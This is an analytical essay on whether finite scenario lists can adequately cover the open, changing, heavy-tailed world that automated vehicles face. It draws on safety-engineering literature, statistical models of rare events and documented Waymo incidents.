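Stipulation mostly replaces the question of whether someone on a board is really a pedestrian with the question of whether the engineers' stipulated class is a sufficient description. This is progress, because the engineers can investigate the second question by measurement, but they can't settle it by definition. The difficulty resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue", because the engineers can define many exact classes and still need a reason to generalise over one of them.

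### Measuring instead of naming

A more radical reply is to drop words for kinds of things and describe everything by measurements. The list might then contain "an object 1.0 to 1.2 metres tall, moving at 4 to 6 km/h" instead of "child". A new kind of vehicle would have a height and a speed like any other, so nobody would need to debate what to call it.

This works well for many purposes. A board rider at 22 km/h needs much the same stopping distance as a cyclist at the same speed, which the old labels obscured. The reply is weaker where two things have the same measurements but behave differently. A wheelie bin rolling downhill can be as tall and as fast as a child, but the child may turn round and run back for a ball. The engineers could add more parameters, such as how quickly a thing can change direction or how well it reflects radar. Whether a finite set of such parameters could classify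 everything by its physical effects depends on how varied the world is.

Measurements also depend on assumptions, because the software must determine where one object ends and the next begins before it can record a height. Two people carrying a sofa could be counted as three objects or one, which changes the height, the width and the number of road users the shuttle has to avoid.

The kind term "person" is especially hard to eliminate. The tests are meant to estimate the probability of harm, and harm chiefly means injury to a person. An engineer can describe the whole encounter in metres and seconds, but still has to know whether the shuttle hit a person or only the bin to say whether the result was a disaster. In practice, the word "person" rarely causes doubt, so it leaves far fewer cases undecided than "pedestrian" does.

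### Whatever the shuttle must stop for

The engineers could instead define a class by the response it requires, such as "anything the shuttle must stop for". This is close to Fuller's view, since it defines the category by its purpose. The woman in the wheelchair, the man in the powered frame and the people on boards all belong to the class, however they are labelled.

The definition matches what matters for safety because the engineers wrote it to do so, but it can't be used by itself to sort anything. The software needs observable features to detect what it must stop for, and the annotators need them to label the recordings. If they fall back on "people and large objects", they are relying on ordinary words again. Waiting to see whether stopping was necessary would give a perfect classification, but too late to act on it.

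As a cautious default, the shuttle could stop for anything in its path unless it has good evidence that the object is harmless, such as a drifting plastic bag. Nobody would then have to decide what to call a new device, as long as the shuttle detects it. The drawback is unnecessary braking, which can injure a standing passenger or cause a collision from behind.

Hart's point about unsettled aims is also hardest to avoid here. Suppose a delivery company starts using small four-legged robots, and one steps off the kerb with nobody near it. The shuttle can avoid it only by braking hard enough to throw an elderly passenger off her feet. The engineers, or the town, would have to choose how much risk to a passenger is worth accepting to save a machine. Better definitions of "pedestrian" or "vehicle" wouldn't settle that, and neither would knowing the robot's exact height and speed. The category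 "anything the shuttle must stop for" doesn't settle it either, because nobody has decided whether the shuttle must stop for the robot.

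## Whether the variety and change of the world defeat every finite list

The four-legged delivery robot is also a difficulty of a simpler kind: when the engineers wrote their list, the town had no such thing. Many engineers doubt that a list can be complete for this reason alone, without any help from logic or the philosophy of language. The world contains too much, and it doesn't stay the same. Poddey and colleagues, who work for the car-parts maker Bosch, have set out this argument in detail. It has four premises:

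1. An open context has infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects.
2. No formal description can capture all of them.
3. The context changes, so characteristics and interactions that nobody has seen before can appear suddenly, even after the vehicle's release.
4. What a description leaves out, or what appears later, can make the vehicle behave dangerously.

If all four are true, a finite list of scenarios leaves out things that can matter, and revising it helps only for a while. Poddey and colleagues conclude, more mildly than some sceptics, that a complex system in an open context will never be free of all risk, and that developers should aim for one without unreasonable risk.

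The argument combines complexity and openness, two properties that *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* distinguishes. A driving context is complex if the things in it can belong to a vast number of types, each with many properties that might matter. Variety and change need separate tests because a context can be complex without being open. For example, a warehouse with a fixed range of 50,000 products is complex, but it is not open because nothing new appears in it.

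### How much infinity proves

The shuttle can meet infinitely many situations, because even a single continuous dimension, such as distance, has infinitely many values. A finite description can still cover an infinite set, as "every distance from 0 to 50 metres" does. There are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so most exact distances have no description of their own, but a list only has to group situations that carry about the same risk.

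The number of interactions between dimensions can also be finite. If an interaction is any combination of two or more dimensions, five dimensions have 26 possible interactions and twenty have just over a million. Covering them all would take a large but finite amount of work.

The sceptic's argument that infinite variety makes every finite list incomplete works only if the world has infinitely many dimensions. There is a fair case that it does. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021) defends a finite list, yet it also describes the open context as infinite-dimensional. An exact description of a pedestrian's coat, for example, would need infinitely many numbers, because the cloth can fold a little differently at every point.

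But most of those numbers make no difference to the shuttle. Suppose the engineers could order the dimensions so that those after the n-th could together change the probability of harm by at most rₙ. The first n dimensions would then be complete within ε if rₙ ≤ ε. A hundred measurements might describe the coat's outline closely enough for the camera, and the remaining folds would barely change the probability of harm.

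A standard result in analysis makes this more general. Suppose each of infinitely many parameters varies within a closed, bounded range, and the risk depends on them continuously, which here means that situations close enough in some finite number of parameters have nearly the same risk. Then for every ε, one finite set of parameters fixes the risk to within ε everywhere. The result depends heavily on continuity, which learned perception may violate, just as it may violate the smoothness that engineers assume between test points. Under these assumptions, a finite list can be good enough even with infinitely many dimensions, though the result doesn't identify which parameters belong in the finite set.

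The sceptic therefore needs a stronger claim than the first two premises, namely that for any finite set of dimensions the engineers choose, some other dimension changes the risk by more than they can tolerate. This is a claim about streets, sensors and software, so nobody can establish it by counting.

### New things and old dimensions

The fact that traffic changes is an argument against a permanent list of scenarios, but not against one that is dated, as a street map is.

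How quickly a dated list becomes unreliable depends on the kind of change. Suppose that four things happen on the shuttle's loop over five years:

- Electric bicycles become faster, and more cyclists ride at over 40 km/h. The list already has cells for them.
- A furniture shop opens on the straight street, and people carry mirrors home every weekend. Mirrors are nothing new, but a risk that was once small enough to ignore has become a common one.
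- Residents take up powered boards. The engineers need a new word, but they may not need a new dimension if they already describe road users by measurements.
- A clothing company sells a coat whose fabric absorbs the infrared light that the shuttle's lidar uses. The list now needs a dimension for how well a surface reflects that light.

Even the coat doesn't introduce a new physical quantity. Clothes have always reflected some infrared light, but the amount never varied enough to affect the shuttle. New things often have unusual values of old quantities, so a list that uses such quantities should go out of date more slowly than a list of named kinds.

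Changes in behaviour are harder to handle this way. If residents learn that the shuttle always stops, some will start stepping out in front of it. Measurements of a person's position and speed don't record what she expects the shuttle to do. The engineers could add a dimension for that expectation, but they would have to think of it first and then find a way to estimate its value.

### The deductive gap

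There is good evidence that omissions can be dangerous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* collects incidents involving self-driving taxis. One taxi was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle, and it drove into the back half because its software tracked only the front half and ignored the rest. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Others dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down the street.

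None of these things was new. Cities have had bending buses for decades, and builders have always had to wait for concrete to set. The incidents are evidence of the world's variety, not of change. They also do little to show that no finite list could have included the missing factor, since "a vehicle may bend in the middle" is a short addition. They do show that capable companies can leave out something anyone could have seen on the street.

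Poddey and colleagues explain such failures by what they call the deductive gap. Developers can reason about the street only through some model of it, such as a mental picture, a written requirement, a simulation or a program. They build their models in steps, and each step keeps some aspects of what came before and drops the rest. The new version can stand in for the old one only under certain assumptions, many of which nobody has written down. If one of these assumptions is false, a gap opens between the model and the real thing. (They use "deduction" loosely, and include models that people build by generalising from observations.)

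The shuttle's engineers might have started with the goal of carrying passengers without hurting anyone. They might then have turned the goal into a requirement to stop for pedestrians, and the requirement into a specification to detect pedestrians by the shape of their bodies. They would then have collected 100,000 pictures of people walking and trained the software on them. The step from "pedestrian" to "the shape of a body" assumes that the body is visible, which is false for the man with the mirror.

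From there on, everyone works from the specification, because dividing the work this way keeps a large project manageable. Sharper pictures and better training can't restore what the specification left out. Poddey and colleagues conclude that the developers have to return at least to the step where they lost the relevant part and redo the work from there.

Without that, the developers can build a system that fully meets its specification and still injures people. The failure is also systematic, unlike a random hardware fault such as a loose wire in one shuttle. Every shuttle with this software will have the same trouble whenever it encounters a mirror.

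### Tests with the same omission

Testing can miss the gap because engineers usually derive their tests from the same model they used to build the system, and they interpret the results with it too. The robotaxi's software would have passed any number of runs in a simulator that represented every bus as one rigid box. Poddey and colleagues call this outcome a "misleading argument" and consider it much worse than missing evidence, because the passed tests appear to support a false hypothesis.

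The error can be large. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the shuttle has a defect that makes it miss one pedestrian in 1,000. She simulates 10,000 crossings, and the shuttle passes them all. If the defect could show up in the simulation, the chance that it never would is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Her confidence that there is no such defect should then rise from 50% to 99.995%.

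Now suppose that the defect appears only when an object hides the pedestrian's body, and that the simulator contains no such objects. The shuttle will pass all 10,000 crossings whether or not it has the defect, so her confidence should stay at 50%, even after another million crossings. She can't tell from the test results which of the two calculations applies.

She needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. Poddey and colleagues hold that developers can discover deviations they aren't already watching for only by observing the real world, but warn that a representative sample of an open context is hard to get. They also want developers to write down their assumptions and keep monitoring them after release.

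All this is a strong reason to doubt that passing the tests on a list justifies trusting the list, but a weaker reason to think that every list has a dangerous omission. Poddey and colleagues themselves imagine an omniscient observer who could classify every combination of purpose, context and vehicle as perfectly valid or not. Developers would then only have to check their vehicle against the resulting boundary. The objection to this boundary is that nobody could find it and that it would be too complicated to manage, not that it doesn't exist.

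### Every picture the camera can take

The shuttle's sensors are digital, and this makes one finite list easy to define. Suppose that the camera produces frames of one million pixels, with 24 bits for each pixel. A frame then consists of 24 million bits, and the number of possible frames is

2^24,000,000 ≈ 10^7,200,000.

At 30 frames per second, the number of possible one-second recordings is about 10^217,000,000. Adding lidar data and extending the recording to the shuttle's whole working life makes the exponent larger, but the total remains finite. There is therefore a finite description of everything the shuttle can react to.

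This list is exhaustive and will remain so however the world changes. A vehicle invented in 2040 will reach the shuttle's software as frames that were already on the list. The list becomes incomplete only if the engineers change the sensors.

It is useless as a list of tests. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion frames per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10^116 frames in total. Nearly all the frames are meaningless speckle that no street would produce. To discard those and keep the rest, the engineers would need a model of which frames a street can produce, and that model could have the same omissions as before.

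The list also fails to give a sufficient description, however finely it divides the inputs. On two different afternoons, the shuttle might approach a parked van and record exactly the same sensor data, though a child is about to run out from behind the van on the first afternoon and nobody is there on the second. If its software is in the same state both times, the shuttle reacts identically, yet the probability of harm might be 1 in 5 on the first afternoon and almost zero on the second. An ε much below 0.2 would be too small to cover both.

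The engineers could instead average over all the occasions that produce this recording. If a child is about to run out on one occasion in 100,000, the average risk is 1 in 500,000. But that figure depends on the town as well as the shuttle. If a nursery opens behind the parked vans, the average rises even though the recording stays the same.

A complete list of inputs therefore remains exhaustive for as long as the hardware lasts, but it does not help with the other kinds of completeness. It does show that an infinitely varied world need not present the shuttle with infinitely many different problems to react to.

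### Sorting situations by physics

A more practical way to cope with variety is to sort situations by how they can make an automated vehicle fail, whatever objects they contain. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* bases its "physics principles approach" on this idea and presents it as an alternative to driving very long distances or storing and classifying recorded traffic. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing, includes a version of the approach and gives guidance on three groups of critical scenarios, related to perception, traffic and vehicle control (ISO, 2022).

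The case for calling these classes exhaustive has two steps. First, traffic situations are unlimited, but driving consists of three tasks: perceiving the surroundings, judging what to do, and controlling the vehicle. A vehicle that did all three correctly would avoid every avoidable collision, so any avoidable collision involves a failure in at least one of them. Second, a limited number of physical principles governs each task. Perception depends on how light and radio waves travel, judgement on how other road users move, and control on the forces that act on the vehicle. A new kind of object can cause a failure only through these principles.

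Braking illustrates how much this can achieve. On a level road, a vehicle at speed v that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. At 20 km/h the distance is 1.6 metres on an ideal surface with μ = 1, and 15.7 metres on an icy one with μ = 0.1. Rain, ice, wet leaves and spilled diesel all lengthen it by lowering μ. If they had no other effect, an engineer who knew μ could ignore the cause:

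P(harm | μ, cause) = P(harm | μ).

One dimension would then take the place of an endless list of slippery substances, including any that nobody has invented yet.

The same thinking might even have revealed the problem with the mirror. A lidar pulse has to leave the sensor, cross the air, bounce off the target and return. An engineer who goes through these stages will ask what could stop a pulse from returning after it hits something, and one answer is a surface so smooth that it reflects the light away from the sensor. She would then test polished surfaces, even if she had never imagined a man carrying a mirror across the street. Her tests would also cover shop windows on a trolley and the side of a chrome tanker.

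Physics is less helpful with learned perception. When a system overlooks a person in a carnival costume, the light may have reached the camera normally and the software misinterpreted the image. Engineers cannot derive from optics a list of the shapes that a trained network will fail to recognise. They can make their list exhaustive again by adding a class for recognition errors, but this class would be little better than a catch-all.

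Judgement raises a similar problem. The laws of motion limit how far a pedestrian can get in a second, but they don't determine whether she will step off the kerb. At low speed the limit may be enough, because a shuttle that can stop for any movement a pedestrian could make doesn't need to predict what a particular person will do. At higher speeds, a shuttle relying on this limit alone would have to brake for everyone on the pavement.

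The claim also has a limited scope. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition of the standard, applies to limited-access highways and doesn't address misuse, cybersecurity or the human-machine interface. It therefore doesn't cover the shuttle's town loop or a passenger who pulls the emergency handle for fun.

Within that scope, the physics-based classes cover every cause of failure. They are more informative than a list completed by an "everything else" category, because a positive rule defines what belongs in each class. They should also survive most changes in traffic, since a vehicle in 2040 will obey the same optics as a vehicle today. The classes help engineers find missing dimensions, but they don't make a description sufficient, because engineers still have to find out which physical quantities matter to their own software, and by how much.

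### A limited number of dangers

The slippery road is also the standard example of what Neurohr, Westhofen and their co-workers call a criticality phenomenon, a factor or combination of factors associated with increased criticality. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Other examples are occlusion and a road user who ignores the right of way. The researchers try to reduce the open context to a finite, manageable catalogue of such phenomena.

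In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) assume that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable, and that these phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information. Neurohr's workshop slides, *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (2021), link the first assumption to finiteness and the second to completeness. The group accepts that neither can be formally proved, but considers both quite likely to hold in some form.

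The main evidence comes from GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed accidents. The researchers began with 166 candidate phenomena that they judged relevant to human traffic. They looked for these in 15,417 urban accidents involving passenger cars and found 116 of the phenomena. Their chart of phenomena per accident covers about 13,000 cases. Of these, 94 (0.7%) showed none of the phenomena, and the most common number per accident was five.

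This is less impressive than it looks, because some of the phenomena are very general. "Intersecting planned trajectories", meaning that two road users intended to cross the same spot, was present in 55% of the accidents. "Intersection" and "speed" are also on the list. Most urban accidents probably involve at least one phenomenon this general. The presence of a phenomenon also doesn't explain an accident. The researchers treat causal analysis as a separate step and have done it for only a few examples.

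The number of phenomena also depends on how finely an analyst divides them. "Occluded pedestrian" and "occluded vehicle" are more specific versions of "occlusion". By March 2022 the group had a database of 299 phenomena at various levels of abstraction, partly because it had added some that matter only to machines with sensors. As with categories of recorded traffic, an analyst can keep the number small by choosing broad enough terms. Neurohr and colleagues concede that whether their assumptions are true depends on what the analyst means by "relevant" and "manageable".

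A short list of factors can still produce an enormous list of situations. Neurohr's slides describe edge cases as combinations of phenomena, and there are about 160 million ways to choose five phenomena out of 116. Engineers can't test them all, so they have to assume that most combinations hold no surprises for someone who understands the separate factors. The accident data partly support this assumption, at least for human drivers. Serious injury or death occurred in 17.2% of accidents with occlusion, 17.9% of those where another road user had violated the right of way, and 20.9% of those with both. But the robotaxi that ignored half a bus shows that software can have difficulty with a combination of ordinary properties that no human driver would find confusing.

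The assumption about traces has a similar weakness. GIDAS includes only accidents that injured somebody. Neurohr and colleagues point out that it leaves out near misses and critical situations that human drivers could handle but an automated system might not. The man with the mirror may belong to this last group. Most drivers would notice the shoes and the fingers and slow down, so the encounter would never appear in any database. A danger that exists only for machines leaves no traces until machines are driving, though somebody might find it earlier in simulation or by thinking about how the sensors work.

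Even a danger that leaves traces may go unnoticed if the database has no field for it. For example, low friction is hard to recognise in a drone's recording of traffic because the recording shows only where the vehicles went.

The catalogue can at best provide a complete set of dimensions for a particular domain, a broad class of vehicles and a certain date. Neurohr and colleagues don't claim even that. They report that new phenomena seem to become scarcer as information accumulates, but they expect changes in traffic to bring more. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in San Francisco and Phoenix, similarly describes its scenario database as converging to a representative set for a given operational design domain after more than ten years of road testing, but a representative set can still lack many rare cases.

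### What learner drivers already know

People learn to drive from a finite course of lessons, and then cope fairly well with a world that the lessons didn't fully describe. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) aims to give automated vehicles a formal version of the knowledge that makes this possible. Learners are taught abstract classes of danger, such as a wet road, along with why it is dangerous (the tyres grip less) and what to do about it (slow down). Because they understand the cause, they can make good predictions in circumstances they have never met.

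They represent it with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow means only that one variable might directly influence another, while a missing arrow rules out direct influence. If arrows run from ice to friction and from friction to stopping distance, but not directly from ice to stopping distance, then in the diagram ice affects stopping distance only through friction. This condition allowed one dimension to replace a list of slippery substances.

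A missing arrow is an assumption that can be wrong. Snow makes the road slippery, but it also covers the lane markings and settles on the camera. An engineer who recorded only the friction coefficient μ would treat a snowy street like an oily one and miss the other two effects. The diagram makes such assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them and check them against data. But they can do this only for variables in the diagram, so the problem of the missing dimension remains.

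Human drivers show that nobody needs a complete list of situations to drive. This is good evidence against the sceptical view that an open context makes competent driving impossible for anything with finite knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that a short list of dangers contains what a driver needs to know, because learners bring other knowledge to their first lesson. A seventeen-year-old already knows that people carry things, that a bus is one object even when it bends, and that wet concrete is soft, so the instructor never mentions any of this.

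The driving test relies on the same background. An examiner watches a learner handle a small, haphazard sample of situations for less than an hour, then allows them to drive almost anywhere for decades. The test is far from complete as a list of scenarios, but it works fairly well because the examiner can assume that the learner sees and understands the world much as other people do. The shuttle's engineers can't assume this about the shuttle, so they could conclude far less from the same hour of faultless driving.

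## Heavy-tailed rare events and the limit they set on learning by testing

The shuttle's engineers could learn from driving instead of trying to foresee every danger. They would run the shuttle until something went wrong, add the event to their list, correct the software and resume driving. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this process "drive/fail/fix" and warns that it may never make a vehicle acceptably safe. The reason is statistical, and it would apply even if the engineers had words for everything the shuttle might encounter.

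### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Philip Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, which he equates with about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and see about 1,000 surprises.

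Suppose first that there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind turns up about ten times during the tests, and with luck the developers fix them all.

Now suppose that there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The vehicle still meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different, so the developers see only about 1% of the kinds. If they fix every one they see, 99% of the original danger remains, and the average distance between surprises grows to

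1,000,000 / 0.99 ≈ 1,010,000 miles.

A billion miles of testing has reduced the rate of surprises by about 1%. To halve it this way, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles.

Before any repairs, the two vehicles have the same failure rate, so the rate alone can't tell the developers which case they are in. Repeats can. In the first case nine surprises in ten are repeats, and in the second only about five in the whole 1,000 are. (Statisticians use such counts to estimate how much remains unseen.)

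The second case is a simple but extreme example of a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many rare kinds of event together account for a large share of the probability. It is extreme because all the kinds are equally likely.

### How quickly the unseen part shrinks

In a more realistic model, a few kinds of event are common and the rest become steadily rarer. Rank the kinds from the most common down, and suppose that the k-th kind has probability

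p(k) = C k^(−a), with a > 1,

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail.

After n observations, the engineers have probably seen most kinds with a probability well above 1/n and few of those with a probability well below it. The boundary lies where C k^(−a) = 1/n, at a rank K proportional to n^(1/a). The kinds beyond rank K have a total probability proportional to K^(1−a). Substituting for K gives the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds not yet observed:

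M(n) ∝ n^(−(1−1/a)).

For a = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the missing mass takes eight times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as much.

In a thin-tailed distribution, the rare kinds soon stop mattering. If each kind is half as common as the one before, like the conditions that might spoil a river crossing in the earlier example, the missing mass is about 1.44/n. A thousand times as much data then cuts it a thousandfold. The table gives the approximate missing mass for this distribution and for three power laws:

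| Distribution | After 1,000 observations | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind half as common as the last | 0.14% | 0.00014% | 0.00000014% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 2.2% | 0.069% | 0.0022% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 9.4% | 0.94% | 0.094% |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 60% | 32% | 17% |

Under Koopman's assumption of one surprise per million miles, 1,000 observations take a billion miles. If the engineers then fix every kind of surprise they have seen, the thin-tailed vehicle goes about 690 million miles between surprises, and the vehicle with a = 1.5 goes about 10.6 million. That last figure is a tenfold improvement, far better than in Koopman's second case, but the next tenfold improvement takes a trillion miles. By comparison, Waymo had reported just over 100 million driverless miles by December 2025.

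Early testing can be very useful even with a heavy tail, but each further gain takes much more testing than the last.

### Describable but never tested

The heavy-tail argument concerns what the people writing a list have had time to observe, whereas the arguments about logic, missing conditions, open texture and change concern what a list can express. Even if the existing vocabulary could describe every rare event perfectly, those events might still never appear in a test.

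Suppose the shuttle's engineers find every dimension that matters, and there are twelve, with ten values each. Their list then has a trillion cells. If the shuttle has 1,000 encounters a day for ten years, it will visit fewer than one cell in 270,000. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the unvisited cells together still hold a noticeable share of the probability, even though most of them may be individually too improbable to matter.

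Engineers can simulate a describable event instead of waiting for it to happen. This is the best reply to the argument, and it works well for any danger that somebody has singled out. But at a million simulated encounters a day, the whole list would take more than 2,700 years, so the engineers have to choose which cells to run. Koopman notes that simulators and closed tracks test only what somebody has thought of. Much the same difficulty therefore remains, because engineers who have the terms to describe every event can still fail to think of a particular one.

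### Are surprises in traffic heavy-tailed?

Koopman's slide on the subject is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and the question mark is deserved. Other engineers tend to treat the heavy tail as established. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which presents a driving simulator built from dashcam videos, describes scenarios as heavy-tailed even within a fixed operational design domain, and explains that each extra hour of driving yields mostly common scenarios. That is true, but it would also be true if the tail were thin. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) more cautiously calls the distribution "long- and potentially even heavy-tailed".

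Evidence for the opposite view has a similar weakness. Neurohr and colleagues report that new criticality phenomena are becoming scarcer, and Waymo describes its scenario database as converging, but new kinds also become scarcer under a heavy tail. With a = 1.5, the chance that the next event is of a new kind falls from 9.4% after 1,000 observations to 0.94% after a million. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to measure how quickly new kinds become scarcer over a wide range of n.

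A decent theoretical reason to expect a long tail is that ordinary things can occur together in many combinations. Suppose there are 20 oddities, such as a fallen branch or a cyclist without lights, and each is present in 1% of encounters, independently of the others. Any particular set of three, with no others present, occurs in only about one encounter in 1.2 million. But there are 1,140 such sets, and together they account for about one encounter in 1,000.

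In this toy model the tail eventually thins out, since five oddities occur together in only about one encounter in 750,000. But real oddities aren't independent. *Dash2Sim* points out that rare objects, road layouts, behaviour and conditions often occur together, so large combinations are more common than the model predicts. For example, a storm can bring down branches, flood a lane and put out the traffic lights within an hour.

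Whether the tail is heavy also depends on how finely an analyst divides events into kinds, as does the number of criticality phenomena. For drive/fail/fix, the division that matters is by repair, so two events are of different kinds if fixing the vehicle's response to one leaves it unsafe in the other. Nobody can determine this from a recording of traffic, because it depends on the vehicle's software. That may be why it has been so hard to settle whether the tail is heavy.

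### The curse of rarity

Koopman's first case assumes that developers can fix a surprise after seeing it about ten times. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give a reason to doubt this when the driver is a neural network. They argue that safety-critical events are so rare that most available data contain little information about them, which makes the events hard to learn from as well as hard to find.

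Their argument runs as follows. During training, a program calculates an adjustment X to the network's parameters for each sample of driving, and applies the average. Let B be the set of safety-critical samples and ρ their share of the data. Suppose that the adjustments from ordinary samples average out to zero, so that everything worth learning is in B. The program could estimate the right adjustment in two ways:

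- It could average X over all the samples, which gives an estimate with variance σ₁²/n.
- It could first set X to zero for every ordinary sample, which gives an estimate with variance σ₂²/n.

Both estimates are right on average. But if the typical size of X² is the same inside B and outside it, then

σ₁² ≥ σ₂²/ρ.

When one sample in a million is safety-critical, the first method needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision, because the ordinary samples add noise but no information about danger.

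The assumption about X² is strong. Liu and Feng think it plausible mainly early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. Once the network drives well in ordinary traffic, the adjustments from that traffic should become smaller, and the penalty probably shrinks with them.

Liu and Feng distinguish this curse from the better-known curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the data needed to cover a space as dimensions are added. Each makes the other harder to overcome. Engineers can simulate rare events more often than they occur and correct for this statistically, but the variance of the resulting estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most such tests have therefore covered only short scenes with few road users.

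The curse of rarity does not depend on a heavy tail. It would apply even if there were only one kind of dangerous event and every list already included it. It therefore adds a separate limit on learning to handle a danger well once it has been seen.

The obvious remedy is to train only on B, which Liu and Feng favour as one approach. They warn, however, that B must include near misses as well as crashes, and that identifying the right samples is hard. Tech Brew reports that Motional, a robotaxi company, finds less than 1% of its fleet's driving data helpful and has built a system to search for the useful part. The curse has not stopped driverless cars altogether. Liu and Feng wrote that none were commercially available, but by November 2026 Waymo had 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

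### One repair for many surprises

If many rare kinds of event call for the same response, Koopman's second case can become his first. Suppose his 100,000 kinds fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and one repair deals with a whole group, as "stop for any large object in the lane" might. Each group then produces a surprise once per 100 million miles, so the developers see each group about ten times in a billion miles of testing, which is enough.

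Koopman accepted part of this in 2018, writing in the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that developers can use observed traffic to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situation, and that this "will help". How much it helps depends on how many kinds of surprise can't be grouped. If 90% of the 100,000 kinds fall into groups that developers can fix, 10,000 kinds remain. The vehicle then goes about ten million miles between surprises, and the rest of the billion miles makes hardly any further difference.

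Some kinds of scene are hard to group together. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes in which a person is touching a pole with a stop sign on it. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground, so the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, so the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The scenes look much alike and contain only familiar objects, but a driver who treated them as one kind would get one of them wrong.

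A better-known reply is that a good driver doesn't need a separate lesson for each event. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work because the tail is too long. He wants vehicles to reason about situations they have never seen, as new human drivers do. His example of a strange sight is a person carrying a disco ball down the street, much like the man with the mirror. He thinks general-purpose vision software handles such sights fairly well, but finds cases that require reasoning about human behaviour harder. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* likewise observes that a rare case needn't be difficult, even if the developers never saw it.

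The most serious objection to treating unseen events as dangerous is that a vehicle can handle some events safely the first time it meets them. The missing mass therefore overstates the danger, perhaps by a very large factor. The objection is weaker against Koopman's arithmetic, because he counts only unsafe surprises, which already excludes events the vehicle handles on first sight. A driver that generalises better starts with a longer distance between unsafe surprises, perhaps 50 million miles instead of one million. The remaining surprises are those it can't handle by generalising, and they could still be of very many kinds.

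Koopman speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to correct when a single network learns the whole task from sensor data to steering, because nobody knows which training data will change that behavior.

### School buses, dark traffic lights and a flood

Incidents at Waymo offer some evidence of what surprises are like in practice.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains why. The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release that August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and after it the cars sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way. The software recognised the bus, so it had both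 the dimension and the value it needed, but it mishandled a combination in which the bus was both a reason to stay and an apparent reason to move. That combination already existed on the streets before the new release made it dangerous.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. At least one violation looked like the others but had a different cause, which the update did not address. In January 2026 a car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal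 accident investigators, reports that the worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus.

Freeway roadworks followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars entered construction zones. In some, the software failed to recognise a closure, so it missed a value. In others, it may have given too much weight to avoiding another hazard, which is again a combination. Waymo updated the software in June, but Rivers counts 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November.

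These two series are poor evidence for a heavy tail. A heavy tail should produce failures that are all different, but these were repeats, involving things that every American driver knows. They are better evidence against the assumption that developers can fix whatever they have seen. Koopman would still call them edge cases, since he now applies the term to anything under-represented in the training data. He adds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, though, the number of edge cases doesn't show how rare they are.

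The blackout of 20 December 2025, which darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, is a better example of a rare event. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation first, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

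The value "dark" was present, but a list that describes one vehicle's encounters lacked a dimension for how many other vehicles are asking for help at the same moment. Engineers could test a car at a dark junction thousands of times without learning anything about this dimension. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and suggests that the problem may be treating each car as independent of the rest.

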